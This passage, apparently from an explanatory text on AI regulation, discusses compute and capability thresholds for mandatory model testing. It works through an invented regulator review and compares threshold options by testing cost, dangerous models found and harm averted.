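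Adding the capability score as an alternative to compute therefore brings in 26 more models, of which eight (31%) are dangerous. That is worthwhile for any duty with a k/h below 31%. The American laws mostly combine conditions the other way, requiring both high compute and high revenue for the heavier duties. This keeps costs down, but it lets a dangerous model avoid those duties if its developer's revenue is low, even when its compute is high.

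Every extra condition also makes the law harder to follow. A developer has to track several numbers, some of which it learns only after training, and it can challenge each of them. Compute is still useful as the first condition because developers can use it to see early on that a test is coming.

### A review with conflicting evidence

The following invented review shows how these choices fit together. A regulator requires full testing above 10^26 FLOP. Each test costs $5 million and averts $50 million in harm if the model is dangerous, so k/h is 10%. The year's results are:

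- from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, 36 models, of which the regulator tested a random 12 and found three dangerous (25%);
- from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 14 models, all tested, one dangerous (7%);
- above 3 × 10^26 FLOP, eight models, all tested, three dangerous (38%).

The models just below the threshold seem to justify lowering it, but those just above it seem to justify raising it. The compute needed for a given ability fell threefold during the year, which favours a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^25. But the regulator has the staff to oversee only 30 tests a year, and lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would require 58. One serious incident also occurred, but nobody has disclosed the model's compute, so the incident doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower the threshold.

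Part of the conflict may be due to chance. If models above and below the threshold were equally likely to be dangerous, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 24% of the time. The gap could also be real, if the smaller models are newer and had more reinforcement learning. The evidence for raising the threshold is weaker than the evidence for lowering it, because finding at most one dangerous model among 14 is quite likely even when the true share is 10%.

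The regulator also has a cheap capability test that costs $100,000 per model. It flagged five of the 12 sampled models, including all three dangerous ones, and four of the 14 just above the threshold, including the dangerous one. Under a fourth option, developers would report all models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP to the regulator. Those up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take the cheap test, and only flagged models and those above 3 × 10^26 FLOP would need full testing. This would require about 27 full tests, which leaves capacity to fully test three unflagged models chosen at random.

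| Option | Full tests | Dangerous models found | Cost | Harm averted minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^26 | 22 | 4 | $110 million | $90 million |
| Raise to 3 × 10^26 | 8 | 3 | $40 million | $110 million |
| Lower to 3 × 10^25 | 58 | 13 | $290 million | $360 million |
| Cheap test between the two | 30 | 13 | $155 million | $495 million |

The fourth option is the best on these estimates, and the only one that lets the available staff find most of the dangerous models. It lowers the threshold for the cheap duty and raises it for automatic testing.

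The choice depends heavily on what share of dangerous models the cheap test catches. So far it has caught four out of four, but a test that catches only 47% of dangerous models would do that about 5% of the time. At 47%, the fourth option would still be worth about $230 million, which is more than keeping or raising the threshold but less than lowering it if the regulator could hire enough staff. For the fourth option to be worth more than simply lowering the threshold, the cheap test has to catch about 73% of dangerous models. Three random tests a year will not quickly show whether it does, so the regulator should hire more evaluators in the meantime and test more of the unflagged models.

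Developers would lose some certainty. Under the old rule, a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP knew it would have to pay for full testing, and one planning 5 × 10^25 FLOP knew it would not. Under the new rule, both would take the cheap test, and each would have to set aside $5 million in case it flagged their model.
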